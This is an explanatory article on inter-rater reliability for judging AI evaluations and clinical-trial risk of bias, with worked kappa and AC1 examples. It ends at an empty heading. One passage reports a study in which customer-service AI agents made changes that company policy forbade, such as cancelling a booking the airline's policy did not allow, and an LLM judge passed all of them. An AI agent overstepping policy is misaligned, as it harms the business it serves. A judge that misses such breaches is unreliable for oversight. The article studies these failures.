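# How reliably reviewers can judge the quality of an AI evaluation

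## What reviewers judge, and how their agreement is measured

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system together with the claim someone draws from it. The test may be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers), a capability test of one particular skill, or a safety test for harmful behaviour. Developers use the results to tell whether a new model has improved, and regulators and customers use them to judge what a model can safely do. Evaluations vary in quality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models. They warn that a loose link between a test and the ability it is supposed to measure can lead to poorly supported claims, misdirected research and policy without a sound basis.

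A reviewer, who may be a person or a language model, reads an AI evaluation and scores its quality, usually with a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Each criterion is a single question with rules for scoring the answer. Other people then use the scores to decide how far to trust the evaluation's result. The scores are only useful for this if they depend on the evaluation and not on who reviewed it, so the basic check is to give the same evaluation to two competent reviewers and compare their answers. But the same pair of score sheets can yield an agreement figure of 0.92 or −0.03, depending on the formula.

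### What a reviewer is asked

GSM8K, a benchmark from 2021, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems. A model gives a short answer to each problem, and the answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the reference answer. Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark like this into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. The phenomenon is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, here multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is answering the word problems, the metric is exact match, and the claim is the conclusion drawn from the results.

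A reviewer of GSM8K might have to say whether the paper reports things such as a definition of the phenomenon being tested, the number of test questions or a comparison with human performance. Someone with little expertise can often check this by searching the text.

It is harder to judge whether the work was done well. GSM8K recognised that arithmetic slips could hide sound reasoning, and gave its model a calculator. Bean and colleagues count this in the benchmark's favour but would have built the calculator into the benchmark, so that scores would not vary with each tester's set-up. They also recommend holding back some questions to guard against contamination, the leaking of test material into a model's training data. When other researchers later tested models on similar new questions, scores dropped significantly, which suggests contamination had occurred.

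Finally, the reviewer may have to decide whether the results support the claim. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. They are less comfortable with extending the interpretation from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". A benchmark can satisfy a reviewer on reporting and most points of method and still lead to too broad a conclusion.

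Medicine has terms for some of these differences that also apply to AI evaluations. Reporting completeness is how much of the necessary information a document contains. Methodological quality is how well the researchers designed and ran the study. Risk of bias is narrower. It is the chance that the design or conduct pushed the result away from the truth. The GSM8K paper does not analyze the errors that models made, which is a shortcoming in method but does not change any model's score. Contamination raises scores, so it belongs under risk of bias. A paper that says contamination was never checked is complete in its reporting on that point, but the risk of bias is unchanged.

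A rubric can confuse what was done in an evaluation with what the paper reports without anyone noticing, because "Did the authors check for contamination?" and "Does the paper mention a check for contamination?" look alike. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) kept the two separate by scoring only disclosure. Two coders read 41 documents, including benchmark papers and system cards (developers' reports about a model), and recorded whether each one stated the facts in full, in part or not at all on eight topics. One topic was whether outsiders could generate fresh questions for the benchmark. A document earned full marks for stating plainly that nobody had published the means to do so. Another topic was whether the model could have looked up answers during the test. The coders recorded only what the document said about precautions, since only the party running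 the test could know whether the model had done so. A high score under such a scheme shows that the document disclosed these facts, but doesn't show that the evaluation was sound.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent scores of the same evaluation agree. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality the rubric is meant to measure.

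A score can be consistent without being accurate. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows this for a related task, scoring AI agents. Im ran agents through 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop, and had a language model judge whether each had gone well. When the judge saw the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it matched the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final state of the database and the actions the task required, on only 56.2% of conversations. In one conversation, the agent cancelled a booking at the customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow it. The exchange ended politely, and the judge passed it. Human annotators found 11 forbidden changes of this kind in a sample of 120 conversations, and the judge had passed all 11.

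Low agreement between reviewers counts against their scores, but high agreement doesn't show that the scores are valid. If two reviewers give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they give the same answer, both may still be wrong, for instance because they share a blind spot or because the rubric has them both judge the wrong thing. Measuring agreement is still the usual place to start because it requires a second reviewer but no answer key.

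### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of evaluations on which two reviewers gave the same answer. Its weakness is that reviewers would sometimes agree even if they were guessing. If two reviewers each independently answer "yes" to a random 90% of evaluations, then on average they will both say "yes" to 81% and both say "no" to 1%, and so agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, removes that part. Write pₒ for the observed share of agreement and pₑ for the share that chance would produce. Then:

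κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The top of the fraction is how far the reviewers beat chance, and the bottom is how far they could have beaten it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. For a yes-or-no question, if the first reviewer says "yes" to a share a of the papers and the second to a share b, the chance term is:

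pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If the reviewers in the example actually agreed on 91% of papers, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

Almost every rival coefficient has the same outer form and differs in pₑ. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, sets the main ones side by side in a single notation. The simplest baseline belongs to the Brennan-Prediger coefficient, which assumes that a guessing reviewer picks each of the k possible answers equally often:

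BP = (pₒ − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

For a question with two possible answers, the Brennan-Prediger coefficient reduces to 2pₒ − 1, which is percent agreement on a different scale and adds no information. Bean and colleagues chose it because many of their questions drew nearly the same answer for every paper, which can give odd values of kappa.

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 for that same situation. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, starts from the premise that reviewers guess only some of the time, when they do not know the answer. Chance agreement then requires two things: at least one reviewer guesses, and the two answers happen to match. For a yes-or-no question Gwet puts the probability of a match at one half. The probability of a guess is not observable, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the answers divide.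 If π is the average share of "yes" across the two reviewers, the estimate is 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when the answers split evenly and falls towards 0 as they become one-sided. Multiplying by one half gives the baseline:

AC1 = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

For more than two categories, pₑ is the sum of π(1 − π) over all categories, divided by one less than the number of categories.

These baselines differ more than their shared name, "chance", suggests. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes chance agreement; each baseline follows from a model of how reviewers would assign answers if they had no real agreement, so changing the coefficient means changing that model.

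### Scales, larger groups and missing answers

Many rubrics use a graded scale, on which a 2 against a 3 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4. Weighted kappa accounts for this by giving partial credit when scores are close. On a four-point scale, linear weights count a one-step difference as 0.67 of an agreement and a two-step difference as 0.33. Quadratic weights give more credit, at 0.89 and 0.56.

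The choice of weights can more than double kappa for the same data. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed the diagnoses that two neurologists gave 149 patients from Winnipeg. Each neurologist placed every patient in one of four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis down to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 64 patients, or 43%. Ordinary kappa for that table is 0.21, but it is 0.38 with linear weights and 0.52 with quadratic weights. A weighted kappa therefore means little to readers who don't know which weights were used.

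Fleiss' kappa is for three or more reviewers and averages agreement over all pairs of reviewers. With two reviewers it reduces to the older Scott's pi, not to Cohen's kappa. Scott's pi estimates chance agreement from the two reviewers' pooled answers, while Cohen's kappa uses each reviewer's answers separately. Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance agreement in nearly the same way as Fleiss' kappa, but adds a small-sample correction. It works for any kind of scale and suits data in which some reviewers skipped some papers. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1, for graded scores.

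The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores, such as a total out of ten. It compares how much scores differ between the things reviewed with how much they differ between reviewers of the same thing. *Reliability of the PEDro scale*, a study of a checklist for the quality of clinical trials, follows the usual practice of using kappa for each yes-or-no item and an intraclass correlation for the total.

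The intraclass correlation has several versions for different purposes. *Convergence of patient- and physician-reported outcomes in the French National Registry*, a study of people with a muscle disease, used the two-way random effects version to generalise to other raters of the same type. It used the single-rater form because in practice one person's score would stand alone. The same choice arises with rubrics for AI evaluations. The average of three reviewers' scores is more reliable than any one reviewer's score, so a figure for the average overstates reliability when only one reviewer will do the scoring.

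### One agreement figure, worked through

Bean and colleagues asked reviewers whether the claims in a paper's results stay within the scope of the definition the paper uses. Where two reviewers had answered for the same paper, they agreed 92.68% of the time, which corresponds to 38 of 41 papers, and the Brennan-Prediger coefficient was 0.854. Readers cannot tell from the two published numbers how many of the 38 agreements were on "yes" and how many were on "no".

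The table below uses made-up answers for illustration. In every column, the two reviewers agree on 38 of the 41 papers, and the three disagreements split two to one.

| | No shared "no" | One shared "no" | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers say "yes" | 38 | 37 | 19 |
| Both reviewers say "no" | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Only the first says "yes" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second says "yes" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
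| Percent agreement | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.03 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.03 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Brennan-Prediger | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| AC1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

In the case where the two reviewers never both say "no" to the same paper, the first says "yes" to 40 of the 41 papers and the second to 39. They agree on 38, so observed agreement is 38/41, or 0.927. The agreement expected by chance is (40/41 × 39/41) + (1/41 × 2/41), or 0.929. Kappa is therefore (0.927 − 0.929) / (1 − 0.929), about −0.03, which means the reviewers agree slightly less than expected by chance.

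If one of the shared answers were "no" instead of "yes", the reviewers would say "yes" to 39 and 38 papers. The chance term would drop to 0.885 and kappa would rise to 0.36, but percent agreement would stay the same.

The Brennan-Prediger coefficient is 2 × 0.927 − 1, or 0.85, in both cases, because it depends only on the observed agreement. AC1 also rounds to the same value, 0.92, in both cases. With no shared "no", the average share of "yes" is 79/82, or 0.963, so the chance term is 2 × 0.963 × 0.037, about 0.07, and AC1 is (0.927 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07). For these same 41 pairs of answers, the chance baseline is 0.93 under Cohen's model, 0.5 under Brennan and Prediger's and 0.07 under Gwet's. When the answers split evenly, all three baselines are very close to 0.5 and the coefficients are nearly equal.

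The one-sided cases are the realistic ones here. Across the whole review, the recorded answers to this question were 435 "yes" (about 96%) and 18 "no". In a double-scored sample of 41 papers, each reviewer would probably say "no" only once or twice.

Bean and colleagues' reviewers were experts who read the papers, but their published agreement figures for this question are almost exactly what two reviewers would produce if they never opened the papers and each answered "yes" at random 96 times in 100. Two such reviewers can expect to agree on 92.3% of papers, with an AC1 of 0.92, a Brennan-Prediger coefficient of 0.85 and a kappa of 0. The published figures are therefore no evidence that experts can recognise a paper that claims too much, and the gap between AC1 and kappa does not show that kappa is broken and AC1 is right.

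The counts are more informative than any of the coefficients. In the case with no shared "no", three papers received a "no" from at least one reviewer, and none received it from both. In the case with one shared "no", four papers received a "no" from at least one reviewer, and one of them received it from both. A reader who wants to know whether reviewers catch overclaiming needs these counts, which the figures 92.7%, 0.92 and −0.03 don't provide. An agreement figure should be reported with the full table of answers, or at least with the percent agreement and the share of each answer.

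### Why rare answers pull kappa down

The effect in the worked example is an old puzzle. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes two "paradoxes" of kappa. Observed agreement can be high while the coefficient is low or even negative, and kappa tends to be higher when reviewers use all the categories about equally often. In Gwet's example of 125 cases, two raters agree on 118 positives and no negatives. Their observed agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi is −0.03.

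Gwet also worked out how the puzzle arises. Suppose two reviewers make mistakes independently, and each has a fixed probability of answering correctly, whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". Kappa then depends on prevalence, meaning how common the trait is among the things under review, but percent agreement does not. If each reviewer is right 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of papers at any prevalence. By Gwet's formula, kappa is 0.81 when half of the papers have the trait, 0.61 when 90% do, 0.40 at 96% and 0.14 at 99%, even though the reviewers are equally accurate throughout. AC1 rises from 0.81 at an even split to 0.89 at 99%.

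Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault. Gwet objects that kappa's baseline uses all the ratings, as though reviewers had assigned every one at random, when most were probably considered judgements. Helena Kraemer and colleagues took the opposite view in 2002, arguing that high reliability is very hard to reach in a very homogeneous population. If nearly all the papers are alike on some criterion, a handful of errors is enough to outweigh the real differences between them. On this view a low kappa is correct, because the scores do not separate one paper from another.

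Both arguments hold, for different uses. Percent agreement is enough for someone who wants to know how often a second reviewer would have changed the recorded answer, whatever the prevalence. But using the scores to separate sound evaluations from unsound ones requires evidence that reviewers recognise the unsound ones, and a sample with hardly any unsound evaluations cannot provide it. Replacing kappa with AC1 does not provide it either. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites the statisticians Werner Vach and Oke Gerke for the same caution, that switching to AC1 changes the underlying model and does not repair the original estimate.

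Studies of AI systems often run into this problem. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored AI models for geographical data. They agreed on 13 of 14 models for one criterion and on all 14 for another, yet kappa was 0.00 for both. For the first criterion, the formula gives exactly zero if one rater assigned the same score to every model. For the second, if all raters gave every model the same score, pₑ equals 1 and the formula divides zero by zero, so the reported 0.00 can only be a convention.

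Comparing weighted kappa with AC2, as Angulo and colleagues decided in advance to do, helps to separate the effect of rarity from real disagreement. On whether documents addressed leaks of a benchmark's source material, their coders agreed on 79% of documents, with a kappa of 0.00 and an AC2 of 0.89, because almost no documents addressed them. Angulo and colleagues called such criteria untested rather than reliable, since the coders had agreed mainly that something was absent. On whether documents broke scores down by subgroup, kappa was 0.18 and AC2 was 0.43. Both are low, so rarity does not explain the disagreement.

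The same caution applies when reviewers appear to improve. Im's two annotators agreed on 65.0% of conversations when they judged whether an agent had followed company policy. After they met and settled on a clearer criterion, they judged again and agreement rose to 74.2%. Kappa stayed at 0.306 because both annotators had become more willing to answer "compliant", which raised the agreement expected by chance.

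### The verbal bands

Researchers usually translate a coefficient into a word, and most use the scale from Landis and Koch. On that scale, a kappa below 0 is "poor", up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 is "fair", up to 0.60 is "moderate", up to 0.80 is "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch chose these labels to keep their wording consistent while discussing a single example, the neurologists' diagnoses. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and did not base them on research into how much agreement is enough.

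Even in their own example, the label depends on how kappa is weighted. Agreement on the Winnipeg diagnoses is "fair" with ordinary kappa or linear weights and "moderate" with quadratic weights. In the worked example with 41 papers, changing one shared "yes" to a shared "no" raises the reviewers' agreement from "poor" to "fair". Applying the scale to AC1 would make their agreement "almost perfect", but this is a tempting mistake. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa and AC1 values are not comparable and that the scale is inappropriate for AC1.

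The bands also ignore sampling error, a criticism that Klein takes from Gwet. A coefficient from a few dozen papers has a wide margin of error. Angulo and colleagues, planning for about 41 documents, expected the 95% interval around weighted kappa to extend 0.15 to 0.20 in each direction, which is too wide to distinguish "moderate" from "substantial" agreement. Gwet proposes calculating the probability that the true value lies in each band, adding up the probabilities from the top band downwards, and claiming only the band at which the total passes 95%. With this method, a small study will often have to claim a lower band than the one its point estimate falls in.

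How much agreement is enough depends on what people will do with the scores, so no correction of this kind can settle it. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* makes this point about kappa in general. *Reliability of the PEDro scale* cites published guidelines that call for an intraclass correlation of at least 0.70 for comparing groups of trials and at least 0.90 for judging a single trial. By those guidelines, 0.70 is enough for a survey of how rigorous benchmarks are as a class, but a regulator or customer deciding whether to believe one particular evaluation needs at least 0.90.

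## How far reviewers agree when they appraise clinical trials

Reviewers of clinical trials, like reviewers of AI evaluations, read the report of a test and judge whether its design or conduct could have distorted the result. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and compare how the groups fare. A systematic review gathers the trials on one question. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes such reviews, introduced a common tool in 2008 for rating each trial's risk of bias. Several groups of researchers have since measured how much the ratings depend on the reviewer. Reviewers usually agree on whether the method of assigning patients was random. They agree much less on the overall rating, for which one comparison of separate teams found a kappa of 0.02.

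### The original Cochrane tool

The original tool has seven items. The reviewer rates the risk of bias on each as low, high or unclear.

- Sequence generation: did the researchers use a random method, such as computer-generated numbers, to decide who got which treatment?
- Allocation concealment: could the staff who enrolled patients find out the next assignment in advance? If so, they could turn away a patient they thought unsuited to it.
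- Blinding of participants and personnel: did patients and carers know which treatment each patient was getting?
- Blinding of outcome assessment: did the people who measured the results know?
- Incomplete outcome data: could the patients who dropped out have changed the result?
- Selective reporting: did the researchers leave out outcomes that they had measured?
- Other bias: did anything else go wrong, such as a marked difference between the groups at the start?

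When researchers want a single overall rating, they give the trial the rating of its worst item. A trial is therefore at high risk of bias if any item is rated "high", and at low risk only if every item is rated "low".

*Evaluation of the Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing the risk of bias* describes a survey of the tool's users. At least 44% of respondents had difficulty applying each domain, Cochrane's term for an area of bias that the tool's items cover. They had the most difficulty with incomplete outcome data and selective reporting.

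### How RoB 2 reaches a judgement

Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019) published *RoB 2*, a successor that they hoped would improve agreement between reviewers. It covers five domains: the randomisation process, deviations from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. Reviewers rate one result at a time instead of the whole trial, because a count of deaths and a patient's own account of pain can carry different risks of bias in the same trial.

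The larger change is that reviewers using RoB 2 answer up to 22 signalling questions, whereas with the original tool they judged each item directly. Sterne and colleagues tried to keep the questions "reasonably factual". Reviewers can answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and "probably yes" has the same effect as "yes". An algorithm converts the answers in each domain into a proposed judgement of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

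Reviewers can still overrule the algorithm if they give a reason. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) explain in Cochrane's handbook that the overall rating normally matches that of the worst domain, but that reviewers may raise it to "high" risk of bias when several domains have "some concerns". RoB 2 therefore leaves room for judgement in the answers, the domain ratings and the overall rating.

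### One domain, worked through

The randomisation domain has three questions: whether the sequence was random, whether it stayed concealed until staff had enrolled each patient and assigned the treatment, and whether differences between the groups at the start suggest a problem with the randomisation. The table combines the criteria and the algorithm in Cochrane's *RoB 2.0 guidance 2019* (2019). In the table, "yes" includes "probably yes" and "no" includes "probably no".

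| Sequence concealed? | Sequence random? | Suspicious differences between groups? | Proposed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no information | No or no information | Low risk |
| Yes | No | No or no information | Some concerns |
| Yes | Any answer | Yes | Some concerns |
| No information | Any answer | No or no information | Some concerns |
| No information | Any answer | Yes | High risk |
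| No | Any answer | Any answer | High risk |

Reviewers have little room to disagree about some trials. In a 1948 trial of anticoagulants for heart attacks, patients admitted on odd dates received the new drugs and those admitted on even dates received the usual treatment, so anyone could work out the next assignment from the date. The anticoagulant group ended up with 589 patients and the other group with 442, which suggests that doctors steered people towards the odd dates. A reviewer would answer "no" on whether assignments were concealed, and that answer alone makes the judgement "high risk".

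Suppose a trial's report describes a computer-generated sequence, sealed envelopes and similar groups at the start. Under Cochrane's guidance the envelopes should also be opaque, numbered in order and opened only once the patient is committed to the trial, but the report does not mention any of this. Three reviewers could read this report and differ on only one of the three questions, the one about concealment. The first trusts an experienced trials unit to have taken these precautions and answers "probably yes", so the algorithm proposes "low risk". The second suspects that staff held the envelopes up to the light and answers "probably no", so the proposal is "high risk". The third declines to guess and answers "no information", so the proposal is "some concerns".

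Such gaps are common. Cochrane's guidance cites a survey in which, even in journals that endorsed a reporting standard, only 45% of trial reports described concealment adequately, compared with 22% in other journals. When a benchmark paper does not mention contamination, a reviewer must likewise choose whether to trust the developers, suspect them or decline to guess.

### Agreement with the original tool

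Hartling, Bond and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Risk of Bias Tool in a Systematic Review*, had two reviewers independently rate 107 trials of asthma inhalers. The team had practised with the tool and written extra rules for this review, such as when to suspect a sponsor's influence. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.40 for selective reporting to 0.86 for sequence generation. For the overall rating it was 0.41, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.62. Two other studies by Hartling's group, on more varied sets of trials, found lower overall kappas of 0.27 for 163 trials in children and 0.21 for 154 trials from general medicine.

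Those figures measure agreement between two reviewers on the same project. Someone who relies on a published rating also needs to know whether a different team would have given it. Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues (2014), in *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, tested this on 109 physical therapy trials from 17 Cochrane reviews. They trained a panel of six reviewers on ten other trials. Two panel members then independently rated each of the 109 trials without seeing Cochrane's ratings, and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers compared the settled ratings with Cochrane's published ratings.

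Panel members agreed with one another moderately well (overall kappa 0.55), but kappa between the panel and the Cochrane authors was 0.02, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.06. Rare ratings do not explain the low kappa, because both groups often used more than one rating. The Cochrane authors rated 66 trials high, 33 unclear and 9 low, while the panel rated 31 high, 74 unclear and 3 low. The panel rated 45 trials unclear that the Cochrane authors rated high. Given these counts, the two groups could have agreed on at most 53 of the 108 trials, and chance alone would produce about 42 matches.

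The disagreement carried over to whole bodies of evidence. Armijo-Olivo and colleagues gave each of the 17 meta-analyses, which pool the results of the trials in a review, the level of risk of bias that most of its trials had. The panel's ratings and Cochrane's led to the same level for at most four of the 17. For ten, the level was "high risk" under Cochrane's ratings and "unclear" under the panel's.

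Moseley, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database*, mainly compared two rating instruments, but their data included 74 physical therapy trials that appeared in more than one Cochrane review. The two published ratings of each trial agreed much better than the ratings Armijo-Olivo and colleagues studied. The table shows kappa for each item. Hartling and colleagues treated blinding as a single item, so their figure for it appears twice.

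| Item | Asthma, same team (Hartling and colleagues) | Physical therapy, same panel (Armijo-Olivo and colleagues) | Physical therapy, panel and Cochrane (Armijo-Olivo and colleagues) | Physical therapy, two Cochrane reviews (Moseley and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Allocation concealment | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Blinding of participants and personnel | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.15 | −0.04 |
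| Blinding of outcome assessment | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Incomplete outcome data | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Selective reporting | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Other bias | 0.52 | 0.32 | −0.04 | 0.31 |
| Overall rating | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.02 | Not calculated |

The agreement score of −0.04 for blinding in Moseley and colleagues' data is probably low because nearly all the ratings were the same, not because the reviews disagreed much. They agreed on 25 of the 28 trials that had both ratings, most likely always on "high", since patients and therapists nearly always know whether the treatment is exercise or massage. The score of −0.04 for "other bias" in the comparison of the panel with Cochrane is more likely to reflect real disagreement, because the item has no fixed content and the panel had its own list of what to look for.

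A 2020 study by Könsgen and colleagues also found that agreement varied widely across Cochrane reviews, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.63. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* cites these figures as results for RoB 2, but given the study's date, the reviews more likely used the original tool.

### Agreement with RoB 2

The signalling questions have not improved agreement as much as their designers hoped. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) asked four raters to apply the new tool independently to one outcome from each of 70 randomly chosen trials. Fleiss' kappa for the overall judgement was 0.16 (interval 0.08 to 0.24). Among the domains, kappa was highest for the randomisation process, at 0.45. It was 0.30 for selection of the reported result and 0.22 for missing outcome data. For deviations from the intended treatment,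 it was 0.04 when raters considered the effect of being assigned to a treatment and 0.21 when they considered the effect of adhering to one.

The raters were not novices, and they removed one source of disagreement by deciding in advance which outcome and type of effect to judge in each trial. They did no practice rounds together. Experience with the tool made them faster but apparently no more consistent. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues report in *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool* that after the first 30 trials, overall kappa was 0.27 and an assessment took 34 minutes on average. Over all 70 trials, kappa was down to 0.16 and the average time was 28 minutes, which implies about 23 or 24 minutes each for the last 40.

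These results do not show that RoB 2 is less reliable than the tool it replaced, because the trials, raters and type of kappa all differed from those in the earlier studies. Preparation also affects agreement. In a later study, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) reached an overall kappa of 0.42 on the last 11 of 16 trials, after writing instructions specific to their review. Hartling and colleagues had reached about the same kappa using the original tool with their own extra rules. Other researchers have since proposed a simpler tool, ROBUST-RCT.

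### Why reviewers agree on some domains and not others

Agreement on sequence generation is the highest or close to the highest in every column of the table. A trial report typically states the method in a phrase such as "computer-generated random numbers", which the reviewer has to find and match to the guidance's list of methods that count as random and methods that don't. But agreement does not guarantee that reviewers followed the rules. *Risk of bias judgments for random sequence generation in Cochrane systematic reviews* reports that published judgements on this item were often inconsistent with Cochrane's own handbook.

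Selective reporting is harder to judge because the evidence is usually missing from the paper. To know whether researchers left out an outcome, a reviewer needs the plan they wrote before the trial, and most of the time reviewers have to guess without seeing it. Hartling and colleagues searched for plans and other documents for 42 of the trials in their sample and found material for five. It changed the rating for three of them.

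RoB 2 sets no numerical cut-offs for missing outcome data. One of its questions is whether data were available for all, or nearly all, participants, and reviewers must decide what "nearly all" means. Crocker, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-of-bias assessment using Cochrane’s revised tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, settled on at most 5% missing. They also set a second limit of their own, which they call arbitrary. If more than 45% of the data were missing, they gave a judgement of "high risk" however evenly the losses were spread between the groups.

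In the 2020 study, kappa was lowest for the domain in which reviewers must judge whether there were "deviations from the intended intervention that arose because of the trial context". For example, patients who know they missed out on a new therapy might look for a substitute elsewhere. Trial reports rarely record whether this happened, so reviewers have to imagine how patients and staff would have behaved outside a trial and estimate whether the trial made a difference.

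Agreement therefore tends to fall when reviewers have to assume a missing fact rather than find a stated one. For allocation concealment, for example, reviewers have little to dispute when a report describes assignment by a central telephone service, but they could defend any of the three ratings when it mentions only envelopes. Kappa for this item ranges from 0.30 to 0.82 in the table, and it was only 0.24 in Hartling's study of general medical trials.

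### Why overall ratings do worse than some of their parts

When the worst domain decides the overall rating, one unreliable domain can undo the agreement on all the others. If the domains are equally reliable, though, the overall rating may lose only a little agreement, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a tool has four domains, 10% of trials have a real problem in any given domain, and two reviewers each judge every domain correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. Kappa is then 0.61 for each domain and 0.55 for the overall rating, if a trial counts as "high risk" whenever at least one domain is high.

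If a fifth domain were added that was so vague that each reviewer rated half the trials "high" at random, kappa for the overall rating would drop to 0.17, even if the reviewers judged the other four domains as well as before. A random "high" from one reviewer would override whatever the two had agreed on elsewhere.

Something similar may have happened in the real studies. Armijo-Olivo's panel and the Cochrane authors agreed fairly well on sequence generation (kappa 0.62), but on "other bias" (−0.04) and the overall rating (0.02) they agreed only about as often as expected by chance. In the asthma trials, 95% of which were funded by the pharmaceutical industry, Hartling and colleagues counted a sponsor's possible influence under "other bias". They rated 93 of the 107 trials at high risk overall with that component and 38 without it, so their own decision about one loosely defined item changed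 the rating of more than half the trials.

Averaging across items is less fragile than the worst-domain rule. Moseley and colleagues calculated the percentage of items on which each trial was at low risk, and the percentages from the two Cochrane reviews had an intraclass correlation of 0.71. An intraclass correlation is not directly comparable with a kappa, but averaging does let opposite errors cancel out. It can also hide a fatal flaw on one item behind good marks on the rest, which is why reviewers use the worst-domain rule. The same trade-off arises whenever a rubric for AI evaluations combines criteria into one score.

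### Why two studies of the same field differ

Armijo-Olivo and colleagues and Moseley and colleagues both compared separate teams' ratings of physical therapy trials, but kappa for allocation concealment was 0.30 in one study and 0.82 in the other. The panel's rules probably explain part of the difference. Its members rated a trial that used envelopes "low" only if the report said that the envelopes were numbered, opaque and sealed, and "unclear" if any of the three was missing. A Cochrane author who accepted less would repeatedly rate trials "low" that the panel rated "unclear".

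The panel and the Cochrane authors may also have rated different outcomes. The panel chose one outcome per review and rated missing data and blinding for that outcome. Twelve of the 17 Cochrane reviews did not make clear which outcome their ratings referred to, and eight gave one rating for all outcomes combined.

Moseley and colleagues compared Cochrane teams with each other. The teams used the same handbook, and their topics must have overlapped, since they had included the same trial. Some teams may have shared authors or read the earlier review before rating the trial. Armijo-Olivo's panel did not know Cochrane's ratings or the purpose of the study, so it could not be influenced in this way. The higher kappas between Cochrane teams may therefore reflect contact and shared conventions as well as clearer judgements, but neither study can separate these explanations.

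Two recent reviews that used RoB 2 show how careful teams can reach different judgements. Crocker and colleagues studied support services for older people living at home. D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2*, studied remote therapy for alcohol and drug use. In both reviews, patients or staff usually knew who was getting which treatment, and reports seldom said whether this had led to deviations from the intended treatment. Crocker and colleagues answered "no information" for most trials, which leads to a rating of "some concerns". D'Souza and colleagues answered "probably no" unless they had a specific reason for concern, which allows a rating of "low risk". Each team wrote down its rule and could apply it consistently, but if the teams assessed each other's trials, they would disagree on most reports that don't say whether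 such deviations occurred.

Cut-offs have the same effect. Armijo-Olivo's panel, using the original tool, rated the risk of bias from missing data "low" if no more than 20% of patients had dropped out and the researchers had analysed everyone in their assigned group, and "high" if more than 20% had dropped out. Under Crocker and colleagues' rules for RoB 2, trials that lost 15% and 30% of their patients could both receive "some concerns" if the losses were balanced.

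### What the ratings cost

Crocker and colleagues had complete records of how long their assessments took for 99 trials. Two reviewers assessed each trial independently, then met to settle their differences. The whole process took an average of 5 hours and 58 minutes of staff time per trial. The total was 591 hours, or about two months of full-time work for two people.

This is largely because the trials had between seven and eight relevant results on average, and RoB 2 requires a separate judgement for each. Staff spent 47 minutes per result, including 17 minutes for each reviewer's independent assessment, compared with 28 minutes per outcome in the 2020 study by Minozzi and colleagues. Each additional result added about 22 minutes of staff time, and each additional report on the same trial added 14. Pairs in which both reviewers had already assessed at least 25 trials still needed 5 hours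 and 15 minutes per trial.

With the original tool, Hartling and colleagues' two reviewers needed a combined 20 minutes or so per trial, including time to reach consensus, although they covered three categories of outcome. Searching for trial plans added about 12 minutes.

In Crocker and colleagues' review, none of the 860 results assessed with the longer process was rated at low risk of bias; 72% were rated at high risk and 28% raised some concerns. Preparation can shorten the work. Reviewers in the 2022 study by Minozzi and colleagues cut their average time from 168.5 to 41 minutes per trial after spending about 40 hours practising and writing instructions.

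### Teams that report high agreement

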